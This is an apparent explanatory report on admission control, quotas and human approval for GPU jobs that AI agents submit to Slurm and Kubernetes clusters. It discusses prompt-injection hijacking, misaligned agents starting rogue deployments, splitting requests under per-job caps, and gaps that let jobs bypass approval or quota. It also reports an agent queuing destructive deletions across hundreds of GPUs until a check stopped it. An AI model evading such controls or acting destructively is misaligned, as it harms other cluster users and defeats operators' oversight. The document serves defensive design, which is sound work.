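# Admission control and authorization of GPU jobs launched by AI agents

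## From an agent's request to a running GPU job

A GPU cluster is a group of computers that lets many users share its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Users normally submit jobs to a scheduler, the software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. A job is a unit of work with a request for resources such as GPUs and time. Admission control is the decision to accept, change or refuse a job after the system has identified the submitter and before it stores or queues the job. Schedulers were originally designed for people submitting jobs by hand, but many jobs now come from AI agents, which are AI models that run commands and call tools on their own to complete a task.

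*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) logged activity on Harvard's research cluster, which has about 2,000 GPUs, from July 7 to August 1, 2026. In that time, 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs and used 724,120 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour). Users running coding agents made up 19.5% of the observed users but accounted for 55.8% of job submissions and 42.7% of GPU-hours. Because agents and people work under the same accounts, the study had to infer this split, counting a process as an agent's if it descended from a known agent program such as Claude Code. People who adopt agents may also have been heavier users to begin with, and the study does not adjust for this.

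### Schedulers, jobs and a running example

The two most relevant schedulers here are Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm is older and runs on more than 65% of the TOP500, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*. Kubernetes is a general system for running containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, and NVIDIA calls it the standard platform for managing GPUs at scale. The two can be combined, and NVIDIA runs Slurm on top of Kubernetes on clusters of over 8,000 GPUs.

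The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, defines a node as one computer and a partition as a group of nodes with its own rules on job size, running time and permitted users. A job specification is the text that describes a job's resources, program, container image, mounts, account and labels to the scheduler.

Take one request as a running example. A researcher asks an agent to fine-tune a model, that is, to train an existing model further on new data. The agent decides that this needs 8 GPUs for 24 hours, or 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours. For Slurm the whole specification can be this short:

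```
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --account=lab-a
#SBATCH --nodes=1
#SBATCH --gpus-per-node=8
#SBATCH --time=24:00:00
srun python finetune.py
```

Nothing in these lines reveals whether a person or an agent wrote them.

### Shell commands, APIs and tool servers

The simplest route is the shell, where an agent runs the same commands as its user. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes an agent that runs on the researcher's laptop and reaches Slurm clusters through the researcher's own remote login. The researcher enters a password and a second factor once, and the agent can then reuse the connection for eight hours. ASCEND includes a submission tool that checks requests against site policy, but the agent also has ordinary shell access. All the scientific cases in the paper used ordinary scheduler commands instead of this tool.

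Work of this kind can run for a long time with little supervision. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that was given a research question and a compute allocation. Over about ten weeks, it submitted roughly 150 training jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. People set the phases and repaired failures but did not choose the experiments. The fine-tuning job above would use 8% as many GPU-hours.

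An agent can also call a platform's application programming interface (API). *NVIDIA Run:ai Agent Simplifies GPU Provisioning, Job Management, and Troubleshooting* (Soper and Kolasani) shows a user typing a request for a one-GPU training job; the agent fills in the job template and makes an authenticated API call. In another example, the same agent creates a project and gives it a quota of 4 GPUs, so an agent with those permissions can set limits as well as launch jobs under them.

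Tool servers give agents narrower access, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering functions to a language model. *LARA* (2026) presents a design for simulating materials in which the model can call a function with named parameters, including the number of nodes, but has no shell or direct access to the scheduler. Separate software turns each call into a batch job that an auditor can trace. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) proposes a facility-wide hub on the same principle, through which any compatible agent could reach instruments, analysis software and leadership-class supercomputers.

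An agent with a shell can write any job specification its user could write, while an agent using a tool server can only set the parameters that the server's tools expose.

### Authentication, authorization and admission

An agent's request must pass three separate checks before the job reaches the hardware. Switch's *Access Control*, a guide from the Swiss academic network operator, phrases them as questions: who are you, are you allowed to do this, and does this follow the rules? Authentication verifies a credential to establish identity. Authorization compares that identity and the kind of action with a list of permissions. Admission checks the particular job against the rules.

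The fine-tuning request shows why authorization and admission need to be separate. If the researcher's credential is valid and the researcher may create jobs in the lab's project, the request passes both authentication and authorization. But if the site requires a second opinion for any job over 100 GPU-hours, admission must enforce that rule because it depends on what the job contains. According to the Kubernetes documentation, authorization uses the username, the action and the object affected, while admission modules can also read the object's contents. In Kubernetes, permission to create jobs in a project therefore covers a one-GPU job and an eight-GPU job alike.

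A request passes authorization if any one of the active authorization modules approves it, but it fails admission if any one of the active admission modules rejects it. An operator can therefore tighten the rules for agents by adding a single admission rule, without first auditing every existing permission.

### The path through Slurm

The request for 192 GPU-hours travels as follows.

1. The agent runs `sbatch`, Slurm's command for submitting a script. The command merges the options in the script with any on the command line, which take precedence, and sends the request to the controller, the central Slurm program.
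2. The controller authenticates the request. SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* lists the methods: MUNGE, a credential service that relies on a secret key shared across the cluster's machines; a similar plugin of Slurm's own; or, for client connections, signed tokens. The result is a verified user ID and group ID.
3. The controller runs the site's submit plugins, small pieces of code that can change or reject a job. SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API* specifies that they run whichever command or interface the request came through.
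4. The controller checks that the options are valid for this user, including the partition and the limits. Limits on accounts and users bind only where the site has turned on their enforcement, a setting that SchedMD's *Resource Limits* describes as off by default.
5. The controller replies with a job ID or an error. `sbatch` exits as soon as it has the ID, as SchedMD's *sbatch* manual page notes, and the job may then wait in the queue for some time. Some limits act here: SchedMD's *Job Reason Codes* includes codes for jobs that stay pending because the request or the account's total use has hit a maximum.
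6. When the job's turn comes and 8 GPUs are free, the controller allocates a node, and the Slurm program on that node starts the script. For the training command inside the script, the controller issues a digitally signed credential that names the resources. The node verifies the signature, switches to the researcher's user ID and starts the program.

In SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, the plugins run before the check on the user's options, so Slurm separates authorization from admission less neatly than Kubernetes does. The user ID from step 2, on which every later step depends, matters more for agents. If the agent ran `sbatch` in the researcher's session, the ID is the researcher's. Slurm does not repeat the submission checks once the program has started. By default, the only remaining controls are the time limit and the power to cancel the job.

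### The path through Kubernetes

Kubernetes places pods, each of which is a container or a small group of containers that run together on one node. Here the agent asks for a pod with 8 GPUs. Kubernetes does not require a time limit, so the agent has to write the 24 hours into the specification as a deadline.

1. The agent's client sends the specification over an encrypted connection to the API server, the single entry point for changes to the cluster.
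2. The API server tries its authentication methods in turn until one succeeds. If none does, it returns error 401.
3. It checks whether the identity's role allows the creation of pods in this project. If not, it returns error 403.
4. Mutating admission controllers run. These may rewrite the specification, for example by adding a default. Some of them are built in, and others call admission webhooks, external services that a site supplies.
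5. Validating admission controllers run. These may accept or refuse but not edit. The built-in quota controller belongs to this group, so if the project's quota has room for only 4 more GPUs, the request fails here.
6. The API server checks the form of the object and writes it to the cluster's store.
7. The scheduler finds a node with 8 free GPUs, and the Kubernetes program on that node starts the containers.

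Edits in step 4 come before validation in step 5 so that the validating rules apply to the job as it will run, not just as the agent wrote it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a rejection in either phase ends the whole request immediately, so Kubernetes never stores a refused pod and leaves nothing waiting. Slurm, by contrast, can hold a job that exceeds a limit until the limit allows it. An agent often creates a larger object, such as a Kubernetes Job, and leaves a controller to create the pod. The pod then goes through the same stages as a separate request.

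On some clusters, a request goes through both Kubernetes and Slurm. SchedMD's *Admission* documents a mutating admission controller that rewrites pods in chosen projects so that Slurm, rather than the default Kubernetes scheduler, schedules them. The controller also rejects unsupported combinations of resources.

### Four reasons a bad job may arrive

Suppose the cluster ought to refuse the request for 192 GPU-hours. The agent may have made a mistake, such as copying the settings of a much larger project when one GPU for two hours would have been enough. Or an attacker may have hijacked the agent by planting text in the training data that told it to train something else. The agent may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues an aim its user does not share, with no attacker involved; it might use the GPUs to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge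 or permission. Finally, the researcher may be a malicious insider who is using the agent to run work for an outside client on the lab's allocation.

In all of these cases, the same specification can reach the scheduler under the same account. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hijacked agent holds its user's valid credentials, so authentication and authorization both succeed and the attacker needs no further privileges. Its examples of where an attacker might plant instructions include the header of an astronomy image file and a temporary directory that several users share. The same reasoning applies to insiders and to agents that have misread their task, because their credentials are just as valid.

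One check can therefore serve all four. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) lists injected instructions, a poisoned skill (a tampered instruction package that the agent loads) and plain model error as a single entry in the threat model, and treats whatever the agent requests as untrusted text. A rule that holds any job above 100 GPU-hours stops the fine-tuning job without anyone having to work out why the agent asked for it. This spares the operator considerable work, because the size of a request is much easier to establish than the motive behind it.

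The four differ in what happens after the first refusal. An agent that made a mistake will probably correct the request or ask its user. A misaligned agent or an insider has a reason to try again with smaller requests, each below the threshold. Checking each request separately would miss this, so the defence is a budget that adds up use across requests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ASCEND's validator applies its budget threshold to each request and does not yet keep a running total. Some harm is also not visible in the request. Metere gives the example of a job that complies with policy but computes from an altered input table and returns a wrong result in the expected form. Admission control can limit what runs and how much of it, but a site needs other checks for whether the result is right.

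### Four views and the questions that divide them

There are four main views on how a cluster should authorize agents' jobs.

- **Ordinary user limits.** An agent's job is its user's job, and the quotas and permissions that already bind the user are enough; *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific workflows, follows this design, with no privilege for the agent that the user lacks.
- **Human approval.** A person should release an agent's job before it runs, and Metere reports that at least one university centre already bars agents from submitting jobs without explicit approval of each action.
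- **Automatic policy checks.** Rules written as code should decide each request, because people cannot keep up with the volume, whether the code sits in the scheduler or in a launch gate on the agent's own tools.
- **Authorization throughout the run.** Permission should take the form of a lease that lapses unless the system renews it, because a job can go wrong long after a sound decision to admit it.

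A site can combine these, and the disagreement is mostly over which one to rely on most. Much of it depends on which job properties a policy can check. The 8 GPUs and the 24 hours are in the specification and the platform can enforce both, whereas "fine-tuning" is only the agent's description of what `finetune.py` does. It also matters whose identity the job runs under. If it runs under the researcher's name, the 192 GPU-hours come out of the researcher's quota and the log may show no agent at all. Zheng and colleagues want facilities to recognize agents as principals in their own right, rather than ban them or treat them as ordinary users. Finally, it matters whether all GPU work passes through the check. One of the machines that ASCEND supports is a GPU workstation where the agent starts programs directly, without a scheduler.

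## The case for ordinary user limits

In the simplest of the four views, an agent is a tool, and the person who starts it is responsible for what it does, just as they would be for a shell script that submits jobs in a loop. That person's existing limits cover every job under the account, so the site does not have to work out which jobs came from agents.

In *Hello Computer*, Lentner (2026), of Purdue University's Rosen Center for Advanced Computing (RCAC), calls for "Proactive engagement, not prohibition." Lentner argues that agents increase the pace of familiar risks, not their magnitude. An agent managing jobs can use up an allocation in hours, but quotas, limits on the number of jobs and node health checks already bound the damage. On this view, a site should strengthen those defences before inventing new ones.

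### Centres that hold the user responsible

Several large academic centres took this position in 2026. RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself." The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warns that "The agent did it" is no excuse for excessive resource use or deleted data. NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre, notes that an agent has its user's permissions and asks users not to let it do anything they would not do themselves. The *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, also makes the user responsible in every case.

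The centres also want agents to send substantial work through the scheduler, where limits apply. RCAC requires this for any nontrivial computation, with an explicit time limit so that a job the agent has lost track of still ends. CHTC wants agents to help prepare and troubleshoot jobs, then submit them through HTCondor, its scheduler, rather than compute on the shared login machine.

The rest is mostly advice about supervision. LUMI tells users to monitor agents actively and to avoid running more than one. CHTC tells them to review commands and not to leave agents unattended for long. NERSC warns that users who have to approve a stream of routine actions stop paying attention to the requests. It recommends a sandbox, an enforced boundary within which the agent can work freely, with approval required only for steps outside it. If an agent disrupts the system, RCAC and LUMI may terminate its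 processes, and LUMI says stricter rules may follow if stability requires them.

### CARC's safety harness

The University of Southern California's Center for Advanced Research Computing (CARC) has gone further and built software to back up its guidance. CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, updated in July 2026, describes a harness, or set of controls around the agent program, that CARC installs on its clusters for Claude Code and Codex. It has three layers:

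1. A rules file tells the model about the cluster's storage, quotas, accounts and partitions. CARC calls this guidance rather than a hard stop.
2. Fixed permission rules allow some actions, deny others and make the rest wait for the user's answer. They deny access to private login keys, for example.
3. A script runs before each shell or file action that the agent proposes. It reads the actual command, then blocks it, allows it or asks the user, and logs the answer.

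In the running example, the researcher would see the job script, including its account, partition and request for 8 GPUs, before `sbatch` ran. If the agent tried to start training on a login node with a standard parallel launcher, the blocking script would stop the command and direct the agent to Slurm.

CARC tested the script with hundreds of made-up tool calls, checking its response to each without running the command. CARC staff then put agents through more than sixty real scenarios during a maintenance window and adjusted the rules. These tests are good evidence that the script does what its designers intended, but weaker evidence of how it handles commands they did not think of.

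The harness also blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's directory, even where ordinary file permissions would allow them. So even a centre that welcomes agents decided that an agent should not have all of its user's permissions.

This view's main weakness is that the user controls which agent program runs. CARC's settings files belong to the system administrator, so users cannot loosen them in the supported programs, but CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of Codex. It says a hard boundary across the cluster would also need network and credential controls. RCAC used to publish settings files for several agent programs but withdrew them after testing. RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)* explains that users install and configure their own programs, and that a system-wide file does not reliably control them. This view therefore depends mostly on the scheduler's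 limits, which apply whichever program the user chooses.

### How Slurm limits a user

Slurm attaches limits to associations, which are database records that combine a cluster, an account, a user and, optionally, a partition. Accounts form a tree, so a limit on the `lab-a` account covers everyone in the lab, while a limit on one researcher covers only that person. A site can also define a quality of service (QOS), a named set of limits and priorities that a job requests or receives by default. Neither an association nor a QOS has a field for whether an agent submitted the job.

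SchedMD documents limits of several kinds. In the names of the settings, TRES stands for trackable resources, which include GPUs:

- Per-job limits cap the GPUs in one job (`MaxTRESPerJob`), its running time (`MaxWallDurationPerJob`) or the product of the two (`MaxTRESMinsPerJob`).
- Per-user limits in a QOS cap the GPUs one person can hold at once (`MaxTRESPerUser`) and how many jobs that person can have running or waiting (`MaxSubmitJobsPerUser`).
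- Group limits cap the same quantities for a whole account or QOS. `GrpTRES`, for example, caps the GPUs that all of a lab's running jobs hold together.
- Cumulative limits cap GPU-minutes over time. `GrpTRESMins` adds up the use of past and present jobs.

Slurm refuses new jobs when a lab has reached its cap on submitted jobs, but queues them when the lab has reached its cap on GPUs in use. A QOS flag can make Slurm refuse a job that exceeds a limit on its own, rather than leave it in the queue. This may suit agents better, because they get an error immediately instead of a job ID for a job that cannot start.

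When several records set the same limit, Slurm normally uses the first value it finds, checking the partition's QOS, then the job's QOS, the user's association, the accounts above it and finally the cluster. If an administrator lowers one researcher's limit to 4 running jobs because of a misbehaving agent, but the partition's QOS allows 20, the researcher can still run 20. For group limits, however, a tighter limit on the account overrides a looser one on the user.

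Slurm enforces these limits only if `AccountingStorageEnforce` includes `limits` or an option that implies it. Otherwise, Slurm keeps the limits in its database but runs jobs under the policies in the cluster's configuration. For cumulative caps, adding `safe` makes a job wait until the remaining GPU-minutes cover its full requested time. The running example needs 192 × 60 = 11,520 GPU-minutes. If the lab has 10,000 left and no other jobs are running, Slurm without `safe` starts the job and kills it after 1,250 minutes, or 20 hours and 50 minutes. The drawback of `safe` is that Slurm lets a running job finish even if an administrator lowers the limit below what the job is using.

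A cumulative cap may also allow more total use than the stated amount, because Slurm normally discounts past use at a rate set by a half-life. If the cap is *C* and the half-life is *h*, a user can sustain a rate of *C* × ln 2 / *h* indefinitely. With a cap of 1,000 GPU-hours and a half-life of seven days, that is about 99 GPU-hours a day, or 693 a week. A site that wants a fixed budget for an agent's project needs to turn off the discounting, which it can do for a single QOS.

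SchedMD also warns that a limit on a particular GPU model does not apply when a job requests a GPU without naming the model, even if Slurm then assigns that model. The remedy is a submit plugin that rejects any GPU request without a model name.

For emergencies, SchedMD notes that deleting an association immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. Lowering a limit cancels nothing.

### How Kubernetes limits a project

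Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, typically one for each project or team. A ResourceQuota, the object behind the built-in quota check, caps the total resources a namespace can request at any one time. As Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* explains, it can also cap the number of objects of a given kind, such as Jobs, which protects the cluster from a program that creates them in a loop. Changing the quota does not affect pods that already exist.

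Anyone who can edit or delete the quota can get around it, so the Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict those permissions. This matters for an agent with administrative rights, such as the NVIDIA Run:ai agent that created a project and set its quota.

A LimitRange sets minimum and maximum resources for each pod or container and fills in defaults where the specification has none. According to Kubernetes' *Limit Ranges*, it is meant to stop one object from monopolizing the namespace's resources. Kubernetes checks these limits only when admitting a pod, so tightening them later doesn't affect running pods.

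Many GPU clusters use Kueue, a system that holds jobs in a queue until there is quota for them. An administrator defines a ClusterQueue, a pool with a nominal quota for each resource, and users submit jobs through a LocalQueue in their own namespace. ClusterQueues in the same cohort can borrow each other's unused quota.

Borrowing puts idle GPUs to use, but it can let a team exceed its nominal quota. In an example from Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, team A has 9 CPUs and team B has 12. If B is idle, A can use all 21 if it has no borrowing limit, but only 10 if its limit is 1. Likewise, an agent in a lab with 12 GPUs could hold 24 overnight if a second lab with 12 were idle and the administrator had set no borrowing limit.

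The second lab gets its GPUs back through preemption. Kueue can evict running jobs from a queue that is over its nominal quota to make room for a job from one that is under it. The administrator has to enable this, because by default Kueue never reclaims quota from other queues. Kueue's *Preemption* describes two main methods. The classic method takes back borrowed capacity for queues within their own quota, while fair sharing evicts jobs until the queues have equal or weighted shares of the capacity available to borrow. Either method protects other teams from an agent that fills every idle GPU, but neither reduces the agent's usage when no other team needs those GPUs.

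Kueue has a similar naming gap. Administrators normally have to list every resource that jobs request, but as Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* explains, they can configure Kueue to ignore unlisted resources. Jobs can then use unlisted GPUs without that use counting against the quota, so a site using this option should check that its GPUs are on the list.

The main controls compare as follows.

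| What the site wants to cap | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one request | `MaxTRESPerJob` | LimitRange, for each pod or container |
| GPUs held at once | `MaxTRESPerUser`, `GrpTRES` | ResourceQuota, Kueue quota |
| Number of jobs | `MaxSubmitJobsPerUser`, `GrpSubmitJobs` | ResourceQuota on Job objects |
| GPU-hours over weeks or months | `GrpTRESMins` | None of these three tools |

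### A week with 12 GPUs

The GPU service of the Edinburgh International Data Facility (EIDF) shows how much computing power an agent could still use under these limits. EIDF's *GPU Service Policies* give each project a default quota of 12 GPUs, 100 CPU cores and 1 tebibyte of memory. Every job has to go through Kueue, and the service rejects jobs without the right queue label.

With a limit of 12 GPUs, an agent can use at most 12 × 168 hours = 2,016 GPU-hours in a week. The fine-tuning job fits within the limit and uses less than a tenth of that total. A second copy would have to wait, because the two together need 16 GPUs. But the agent could run seven such jobs one after another and fill the other 4 GPUs with smaller work, reaching 2,016 GPU-hours without breaking a rule. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin ran for ten weeks used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which this quota would allow in just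 over eight days.

EIDF also stops any job after 35 days by default. If the agent left out the 24-hour deadline and the program hung, the job could hold 8 GPUs for 35 days and use 6,720 GPU-hours, 35 times what the researcher intended. EIDF encourages users to set a shorter maximum for this reason.

Suppose the site had instead capped each job at 100 GPU-hours and set no limit on the total. The 192 GPU-hour request would fail, but two requests for 96 would pass, and so would twenty more. A per-job cap of *c* limits *n* jobs only to a total of *n* × *c*, and the agent chooses *n*. An agent can run up a large total without intending to evade the cap. *YOL-No* (Ross, 2026), a talk by a member of CHTC's staff, gives the example of an agent that submits 10,000 separate jobs because the user told it to "run at scale." If each job used one GPU-hour, it would use only 1% of the cap, but the total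 would be 10,000 GPU-hours. A limit on the number of jobs in the queue would slow the agent down but would not bound the total, because each finished job makes room for another.

A cap on GPUs held at once limits total use over any fixed period to the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours. It also slows the work down. At 12 GPUs, the 10,000 jobs would take about five weeks, which gives someone a reasonable chance to notice. A cumulative cap alone doesn't cause this delay. An agent with a budget of 2,016 GPU-hours and access to 500 idle GPUs could use it all in about four hours. A site that relies on ordinary limits therefore needs both caps.

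### Limits of the quota argument

A quota limits the loss from a bad job but doesn't restrict what the job is for. All four kinds of bad job from the previous section can fit within it. The case for ordinary user limits is strongest when the agent has copied the wrong settings, because the lab then loses at most its allowance. But if a hijacked agent trains a model for an attacker, or an insider runs a client's work, the quota admits the job just as it would admit honest research. Two thousand GPU-hours may be a tolerable loss to a university and still be enough for work it would never have approved.

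An agent also inherits the user's whole allowance. The researcher asked for one fine-tuning run, but the agent can use everything the project has, including the share that colleagues were counting on. A site could give agents separate quotas, but it would first have to identify which jobs come from agents. Operators may also have set quotas assuming that most people use only part of theirs. Kubernetes allows a cluster's quotas to add up to more than its capacity and handles contention on a first-come, first-served basis. That works while most projects are quiet, but less well if many of them run agents that submit work day and night. Lentner's distinction between pace and magnitude is weakest here, because on a shared system a faster pace for one user means a longer wait for another.

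Ross values hard limits because users cannot opt out of them and they apply to any agent, but worries that people may come to treat the absence of a refusal as permission: "It didn't hit my quota, so it must be ok!" Ross makes the same complaint about rules files, approved tools and training, and recommends a mixture of them all. This is an experienced operator's judgment rather than a measured effect. If it is right, it undermines the case for ordinary user limits, because the quota is supposed to be a backstop for a user who is paying attention.

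METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that an attacker had found a researcher's agent dashboard on the public internet in March 2026. A software flaw had silently disabled the dashboard's login check. The attacker got an agent to reveal the API key it used to call AI models, and over three weeks consumed credits worth about $600,000. The model developer had given METR the credits for free.

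METR gives three reasons why it missed this. Its staff were used to heavy token use and to frequent, often spurious, rate-limit errors from large evaluations. Not all users could see the data on rate-limited requests in its usage dashboard. And because METR was not paying, nothing naturally capped its spending, and there was no way at the time to set a limit on that kind of key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and set up monitoring for unusual key use.

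The stolen resource was access to models, not GPU jobs, but the incident still supports hard limits. A thief with the credentials of a project at EIDF's default quota could have used at most 6,048 GPU-hours in three weeks, and the operator would have known that maximum in advance. The incident also counts against relying on the accountable user to notice misuse. METR has technical expertise and security monitoring, yet $200,000 a week of stolen use looked like ordinary work. A lab whose agents routinely fill its quota would have similar trouble noticing misuse, because stolen use would change the total very little.

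### The risk of driving agents out of sight

Defenders of the permissive approach can reply that prohibiting agents is worse. Under a ban such as the one at a university centre in Arizona, a researcher who finds agents useful may keep using them without telling the centre. The agent's commands would still arrive under the researcher's account. The centre would lose the chance to give the agent accurate information about the cluster, and a user whose agent caused trouble would have a reason to hide it.

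Openness about agent use can help a centre. In *AI Agents on HPC*, Aalto Scientific Computing, at Aalto University in Finland, asks users to say which agents they run and how, directs coding tools to a dedicated login server, and offers to go through the logs with anyone who suspects that an agent has gone wrong. Lentner similarly asks researchers to report bad job scripts and wrong advice so that failures become visible. Other centres make the approved route easy. CHPC at the University of Utah and Stanford's Sherlock cluster both offer coding agents as ready-made software modules, and Utah's modules come with instructions about its clusters and policies.

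It is uncertain how many researchers would hide their use of agents under a ban, and the case for openness rests mainly on operators' experience of how users behave. RCAC's failure to control agent programs through settings files suggests that a ban would be hard to enforce technically. But this argument supports allowing agents, and a site could allow them openly while still requiring a person to release the agents' larger jobs.

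## The case for human approval of agent jobs

Unlike a quota, a person can judge what a job is for. The researcher in the running example knows they asked for one fine-tuning run on the lab's own data. If the agent proposes to train a different model, or asks for eight GPUs where one would do, the researcher can notice before the job uses any resources. Narasimha (2026) similarly argues in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that automatic rules can forbid arguments known to be harmful but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise.

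### Arizona and Fred Hutch

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* bars agents from creating, submitting, modifying or operating jobs without the user's explicit approval. The university permits ordinary machine learning jobs, language-model inference and coding assistants that edit code under supervision. Agents may also execute commands that the user reviews and approves, which the university classes as permitted with restrictions. It prohibits agents from running unattended, starting further agents, doing heavy computation on login nodes and taking destructive actions without supervision. Its reasons are that agents can do things the researcher did not intend, flood a shared system with jobs and damage data, and that their behaviour is hard to reconstruct after an incident.

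The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* also bans workflows in which an agent acts repeatedly, without individual approval, until it reaches a goal the user has set. Its examples include resubmitting jobs based on earlier results and changing a resource request before trying again. Safeguards that exist only in the agent's prompt do not count as human oversight. These rules would exclude Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project, in which the agent chose the experiments. They would allow the fine-tuning job if the researcher approved the `sbatch` command, because the policy restricts who operates the cluster, not what the job computes.

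Like the more permissive centres, Arizona holds users responsible for everything done under their accounts. Its staff may also stop a job before they know what the user intended if it looks like the work of a poorly supervised agent.

Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, advises researchers to have AI tools write workflow files, in languages such as WDL or Nextflow, but not to let the tools submit or manage jobs. A workflow file lists the steps of an analysis and how they depend on each other. The researcher reviews the file before it uses shared resources, and one review can cover every job in the workflow. The researcher can also publish and rerun the file, whereas an agent working directly would leave a series of one-off submissions.

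In both centres, the user approves the agent's jobs. This can stop a mistaken, hijacked or misaligned agent, but not a malicious insider, who would approve their own job.

### Holding a job until someone releases it

Many agent programs can ask for permission before they run a command, but users can often turn these prompts off. An approval queue in the scheduler works with any agent program.

In Slurm, the basic tool is a hold, which sets a waiting job's priority to 0 so that it cannot start. A hold has no effect on a job that is already running. According to Debian's copy of the Slurm manual, a job's owner can release an owner's hold, but only an administrator can release an administrator's hold. An agent in the researcher's session counts as the job's owner and could release an owner's hold, so an approval queue needs administrators' holds. A site could have its submit plugin hold every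 job above a chosen size, but should check that the plugin places administrators' holds.

When a Job is created with its `suspend` field set to true, Kubernetes stores it but creates no pods until the field is changed to false. The Job's deadline counts from this release, so a researcher who takes a day to respond does not use up a 24-hour limit. *KEP-2232*, the Kubernetes proposal that introduced the feature, notes that administrators may want to use admission webhooks to restrict who can set or change the field. An approval queue needs this restriction, because an agent that can edit its own Job could otherwise release it.

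A suspended Job can also change. Since version 1.36, Kubernetes has by default let clients edit a suspended Job's resource requests, even if another client created it. Someone could approve a one-GPU job that later starts with eight GPUs. The service that releases the Job should therefore compare it with what the approver saw, and the site should block edits after approval.

Kueue has a more complete mechanism, the admission check, which lets a separate program called a controller help decide whether a job starts. If the controller consults a person, the process in Kueue's *Admission Check* would run as follows.

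1. Kueue reserves quota for the job, here 8 GPUs.
2. The check begins as Pending. The controller sends the request to the approver and waits.
3. If the approver agrees, the controller sets the check to Ready. Kueue admits the job once all its checks are Ready.
4. If nobody is available, the controller can set the check to Retry. Kueue then releases the quota and returns the job to the queue, after a delay if the controller asks for one.
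5. If the approver refuses, the controller sets the check to Rejected. Kueue releases the quota and deactivates the job.

Because quota is reserved before approval, an approved job does not have to compete for it again, but a slow answer ties it up. If the agent submits the fine-tuning job at 6 p.m. and the researcher approves it at 9 the next morning, the reservation holds 8 × 15 = 120 GPU-hours of quota. A controller could avoid most of this by setting the check to Retry after a few minutes without an answer. It would record any later approval and set the check to Ready as soon as Kueue next reserved quota for the job.

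An approver can also withdraw permission after admission, because Kueue evicts a running job if its check moves to Retry or Rejected. However, Kueue can currently admit a job without waiting for a queue-wide check if it has not matched the job to any of the resource types that the queue manages. Jobs using GPUs that the queue does not list could therefore bypass both approval and quota.

### What makes an approval sound

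An approval is useful only if the approver understands the request and the cluster then runs exactly that request. Narasimha's framework, published in October 2026, covers agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent, and lets the agent act only through a gateway that can suspend its calls. The gateway shows the approver who made the request and why, the exact arguments, and a dry run of the changes. The approval applies to a hash of the tool and its arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The approval also expires, so the agent cannot save it for later.

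For the fine-tuning job, the hash would need to cover more than the job specification, which only names `finetune.py`. If the agent edited that file after the approval, the specification and its hash would stay the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar problem with permission prompts, where a person who approves an ordinary-looking command to run a Python script also approves whatever code is inside it. It examined 290 incident reports and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. A site can reduce the risk of unapproved edits by copying the program to a place where the agent cannot edit it, including the copy in the hash, and running the job from there.

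Even exact arguments may not be enough for a good decision. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an agent. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
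|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers with the best interface still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, so the percentages may not apply to GPU jobs. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer connected them to earlier steps, and approvers of GPU jobs will probably face the same problem. To judge a request for 8 GPUs, for example, they need to see the original instruction, where the training data came from and what the agent has already run.

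### Which actions need a person

Narasimha does not propose approval for everything. The framework grades autonomy by the kind of action and by how much damage it could do in each environment:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as preparing a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the result |
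| Act, such as changing a running system | Automatic | Automatic, with notice | Approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a workload | Approval | Approval | Denied |

On a shared GPU cluster, checking the queue would count as observing, writing a job specification as proposing, and submitting it as acting. Fred Hutch's advice would in effect stop agents at the second row. Cancelling jobs belongs in the last row, since an agent that cancels the wrong ones can destroy days of other people's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in one long internal session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check stopped the commands. The framework is a design, and Narasimha reports no measurements of how well it works or how many approvals it would require.

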